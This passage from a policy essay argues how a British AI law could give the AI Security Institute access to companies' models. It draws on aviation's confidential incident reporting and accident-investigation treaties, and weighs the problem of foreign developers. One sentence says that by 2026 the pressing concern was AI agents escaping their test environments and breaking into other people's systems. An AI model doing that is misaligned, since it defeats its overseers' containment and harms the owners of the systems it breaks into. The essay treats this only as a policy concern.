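Parliament could make a similar distinction for AI. A regulator could act on the results of AISI's tests but couldn't penalise a company on the basis of details it had volunteered to help the testers. Companies could also have 90 days to answer each of AISI's findings, which would show for the first time how many weaknesses they leave unfixed.

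American experience suggests that pilots care who receives their reports. In 1975 the US aviation regulator set up a confidential scheme for reporting mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which had no power over them, began receiving the reports instead, and pilots have used the scheme ever since.

The comparison with aviation is limited because air accident investigators usually start with an undeniable crash, whereas AISI needs a company's help before anything has gone wrong. The business committee also wants AISI's evidence to inform enforcement, which would link evidence-gathering and enforcement more closely than in aviation. Still, aviation is good evidence that people can remain candid despite enforcement if a separate body handles it and the law protects what they volunteer. It is also a strong argument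 against making AISI the regulator.

### Outdated duties and foreign companies

A British AI law drafted in 2023 would probably have concentrated on chatbots that give out dangerous information. By the summer of 2026 the more pressing problem was agents that escape their test environments and break into other people's systems. AISI could have spent those years running tests that the law required but that no longer mattered much, with its best people tied up in paperwork. Parliament is slow to amend flawed laws, and after more than two years it has not produced a first version of an AI law.

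This is a good argument against putting particular tests or thresholds in an Act, but a weaker one against having an Act at all. Parliament didn't list ARIA's research topics, and the rules for air accidents give investigators a purpose and powers without specifying which part of an aircraft to examine first. An AI law could establish a right of access, a duty to report to Parliament and a right of appeal, and let ministers update the rest through regulations. MPs would have less control over those regulations, because they can usually only accept or reject them as a whole.

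The hardest problem is that most of the companies are foreign. AISI reportedly lost access for 17 days in the autumn after a request from the White House, which no British law could have overruled. A company that disliked British rules could release its model elsewhere first, or leave Britain out altogether. British businesses would then lose a useful product, and AISI would lose access to a model it might have seen under a voluntary agreement. A right of access would add almost nothing for Chinese models that anyone can already download.

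Some companies may be willing to accept rules. OpenAI now says that governments should impose safety requirements on frontier developers, including independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The article notes that rich companies can more easily afford expensive testing, so OpenAI may gain from the rules it recommends. Supporting regulation in general also doesn't commit the company to giving British officials an unreleased model when Washington objects.

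A British law would have most force over models that companies want to sell in Britain. The EU and Australia are also relying on companies wanting access to their markets, and a company would lose more by avoiding all three markets than by avoiding one. But a company could still refuse AISI access to a model until the day it was ready to sell it, leaving little time for testing.

Aviation addresses this problem through a treaty. When an aircraft crashes, the countries that designed and built it can send representatives to the investigation, which gives a foreign manufacturer's government a reason to cooperate. Burnham's compact could do something similar for AI, but the United States would have to agree to it. The business committee wants ministers to publish their negotiating aims, including cooperation on access to models, by mid-February 2027. It also says they shouldn't wait for a treaty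 before legislating at home.
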